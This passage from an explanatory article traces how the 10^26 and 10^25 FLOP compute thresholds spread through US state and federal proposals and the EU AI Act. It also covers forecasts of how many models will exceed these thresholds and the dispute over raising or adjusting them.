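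| Proposal or law | Test besides 10^26 | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule, September 2024 | None | Quarterly reports | Never completed |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety measures, audits, ability to shut a model down | Vetoed |
| Export framework, January 2025 | Weights not openly published | Licence to export weights | Not enforced |
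| California SB 53, September 2025 | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety plans, incident reports | Signed in December 2025 with changes |

These texts contain no new derivation of 10^26. Those meant to cover fewer companies add a second test and keep the same threshold.

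Since the revocation, federal bills and orders have differed on whether to use a compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would require developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on a classified test of hacking ability instead of a compute threshold.

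### The number of models above each threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow. When Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, no known model had passed 10^26 FLOP, so the bill's threshold covered only future models. By the time he signed Senate Bill 53, which used the same threshold, at least one model already on sale had passed it.

Heim and Koessler counted about four models above 10^25 in July 2024. By April 2025, according to Kumar and Manning, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26. Part of the increase came from better estimates of older models.

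Epoch AI later listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and 22 others that it could not rule out. It put only two above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. It had too little information to give a figure for several of the others, including OpenAI's o3.

Two models from the French company Mistral, whose complaints had shaped the negotiations of late 2023, are on the list. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released less than three months after the EU agreement, used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that its successor used 2.1 × 10^25. The first estimate is too close to the threshold to be conclusive. Still, within about a year, European developers no longer had the exemption that 10^25 seemed to offer them in December 2023.

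Two research groups have forecast the counts.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | – | about 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2030 | – | over 200 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

The figures for 2027 and 2030 come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), whose ranges run from a conservative to an aggressive scenario. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. The forecasts agree fairly well, since steady growth between Epoch AI's two central figures would give somewhat over 100 models above 10^26 at the end of 2028.

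On the central projection, about as many models will be above the American threshold at the start of 2027 as were above the European one in spring 2025. These counts cover only notable models that outsiders know about. Epoch AI also counts variants of the same base model as a single model, which a regulator might not do.

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute that companies will use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower weighted three times as heavily. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training models for release, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In those years companies used roughly ten times as much compute in total on models ten times the size, so each tenfold range of sizes contained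 about the same number of models.

Their median forecast for the top band, meaning models within a factor of ten of the largest, is 14 to 16 a year. This leads to a rough rule. If F is the largest training run of the year and L is the threshold, the number of new models above the threshold is about

15 × log₁₀(F / L).

With F set to Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule gives 25 new models above 10^25 and 10 above 10^26 for 2025. If F grows 4.1-fold a year, the number of new models above each threshold rises by about nine a year. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore excludes 15 models a year, but at that growth rate the annual count above 10^26 would reach 25 in well under two years.

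### The dispute over raising 10^25

EU officials were discussing the 10^25 threshold before its duties began to apply. In an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising it to 10^26. The team included Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, whose earlier research had helped make the case for measuring compute. The researchers expected 10^25 to cover too many models, including previous generations that probably posed no systemic risk, and thought the regulator should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The editors stress that the advice is not the Commission's position.

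The study supports 10^26 on the basis of workload. It cites no danger that begins at 10^26 operations and concedes that the best threshold is unclear. Its forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, so the workload could have been trivial or impossible to handle.

Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Based on Grok-3, it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025. If the largest run had then grown 4.5-fold a year, the threshold would have reached 10^26 around August 2025, when the EU duties began to apply, and about 7 × 10^26 by December 2026. A fixed 10^26 would have suited the study's purpose for only a short time, which is why they wanted reviews twice a year.

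Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead. At the rate of progress Scharre estimated, matching the abilities of a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023 would now take only about 5 × 10^23. A threshold meant to catch dangerous abilities should therefore have fallen towards that level, while one meant to catch the leading models should have risen towards 7 × 10^26, more than a thousand times higher.

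Erben and colleagues chose to target the leading models, partly because a lower threshold would cover many old ones. They suggested that the European Commission designate capable smaller models individually. The Commission has described the threshold's purpose in similar terms, saying that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". It added that it could also introduce further thresholds.

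Neither direction solves the problem that training compute may be becoming less closely tied to capability. Developers increasingly get their gains from later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. Erben and colleagues point to R1, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of its compute on training after the initial stage. If developers kept improving one base model with little compute, no compute threshold would reliably identify the best models. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this yet, but wrote that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

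According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany pushed to raise the threshold at which the Act's heavier rules for models begin, to reduce the burden on local companies. In 2023, the two countries had tried and failed to keep binding rules for models out of the Act. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has campaigned on the dangers of AI, also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief national governments on September 18, 2025, and did not want to tie the matter to its broader simplification of EU digital law.

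### What the Commission changed instead

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission kept the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which it could change only by delegated act, but revised the numbers it had chosen itself. Its draft that spring would have treated a model that generates text or images as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. The final guidelines raised that figure to 10^23.

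The Commission also rewrote its test for companies that modify someone else's model. In the draft, a modification counted if it used more than a third of the relevant threshold, which for systemic risk was a third of 10^25. According to the Commission, the final version uses a third of the compute used to train the original model, so the limit rises with the size of that training run, unlike the threshold in the Act. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit rose from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 1.3 × 10^25.

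Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought the whole approach flawed. EU technology laws usually avoid favouring one technology, but a FLOP count ties the rules to a particular way of computing. He also asked how the Commission would audit the totals, which is still an open question. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and the US both relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

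The review of the 10^25 threshold has moved slowly. In February 2026 it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but work on the other criteria for systemic risk was not, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months, and saw a tension between keeping up with the market and giving companies predictable rules.

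The European Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". On August 2, 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models, and it has apparently announced no change to the threshold since.

### Convenience, precedent and the question of origin

The number 10^26 has outlasted the administration that introduced it, the law behind the original duty and the officials who worked on it. Legislators in California and New York kept it even though they had different legal powers and wanted different duties, which suggests that it did not depend on the personal influence of a few White House advisers.

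Later laws adopted compute thresholds partly for convenience. A legislator who needs a definition of a frontier model can take one that companies have already used in reports to the government. Ansari regards the order as proof that officials could administer compute-based reporting, though nobody tested whether the reports were accurate. Convenience favours compute in general, but precedent better explains the particular exponent. Copying it saved legislators from defending their own number and spared companies from applying several definitions to the same model.

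The American number was a stronger precedent in the US than in Europe. European negotiators started from it but abandoned it within nine days because they wanted their rules to cover models already on sale. American legislators had no such reason to change it in 2024, when 10^26 exempted every existing model and so made new duties easier to accept. By late 2025 the threshold no longer exempted every existing model, and legislators limited the burden with tests of revenue and cost.

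The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored Senate Bill 1047, and people who had worked on compute governance before the order continued to advise governments after it. The number may therefore have persisted partly because the community that promoted it in 2023 was still involved in policy. Copying is still the simpler explanation for the exponent, since the bills reuse phrases from the order.

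The later laws provide almost no evidence about who first chose 10^26. Their drafters copied the order or texts derived from it, and they would have done so whether the figure had come from RAND, from *Frontier AI Regulation* or from a White House official with an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so each later match leaves the odds between those candidates unchanged.
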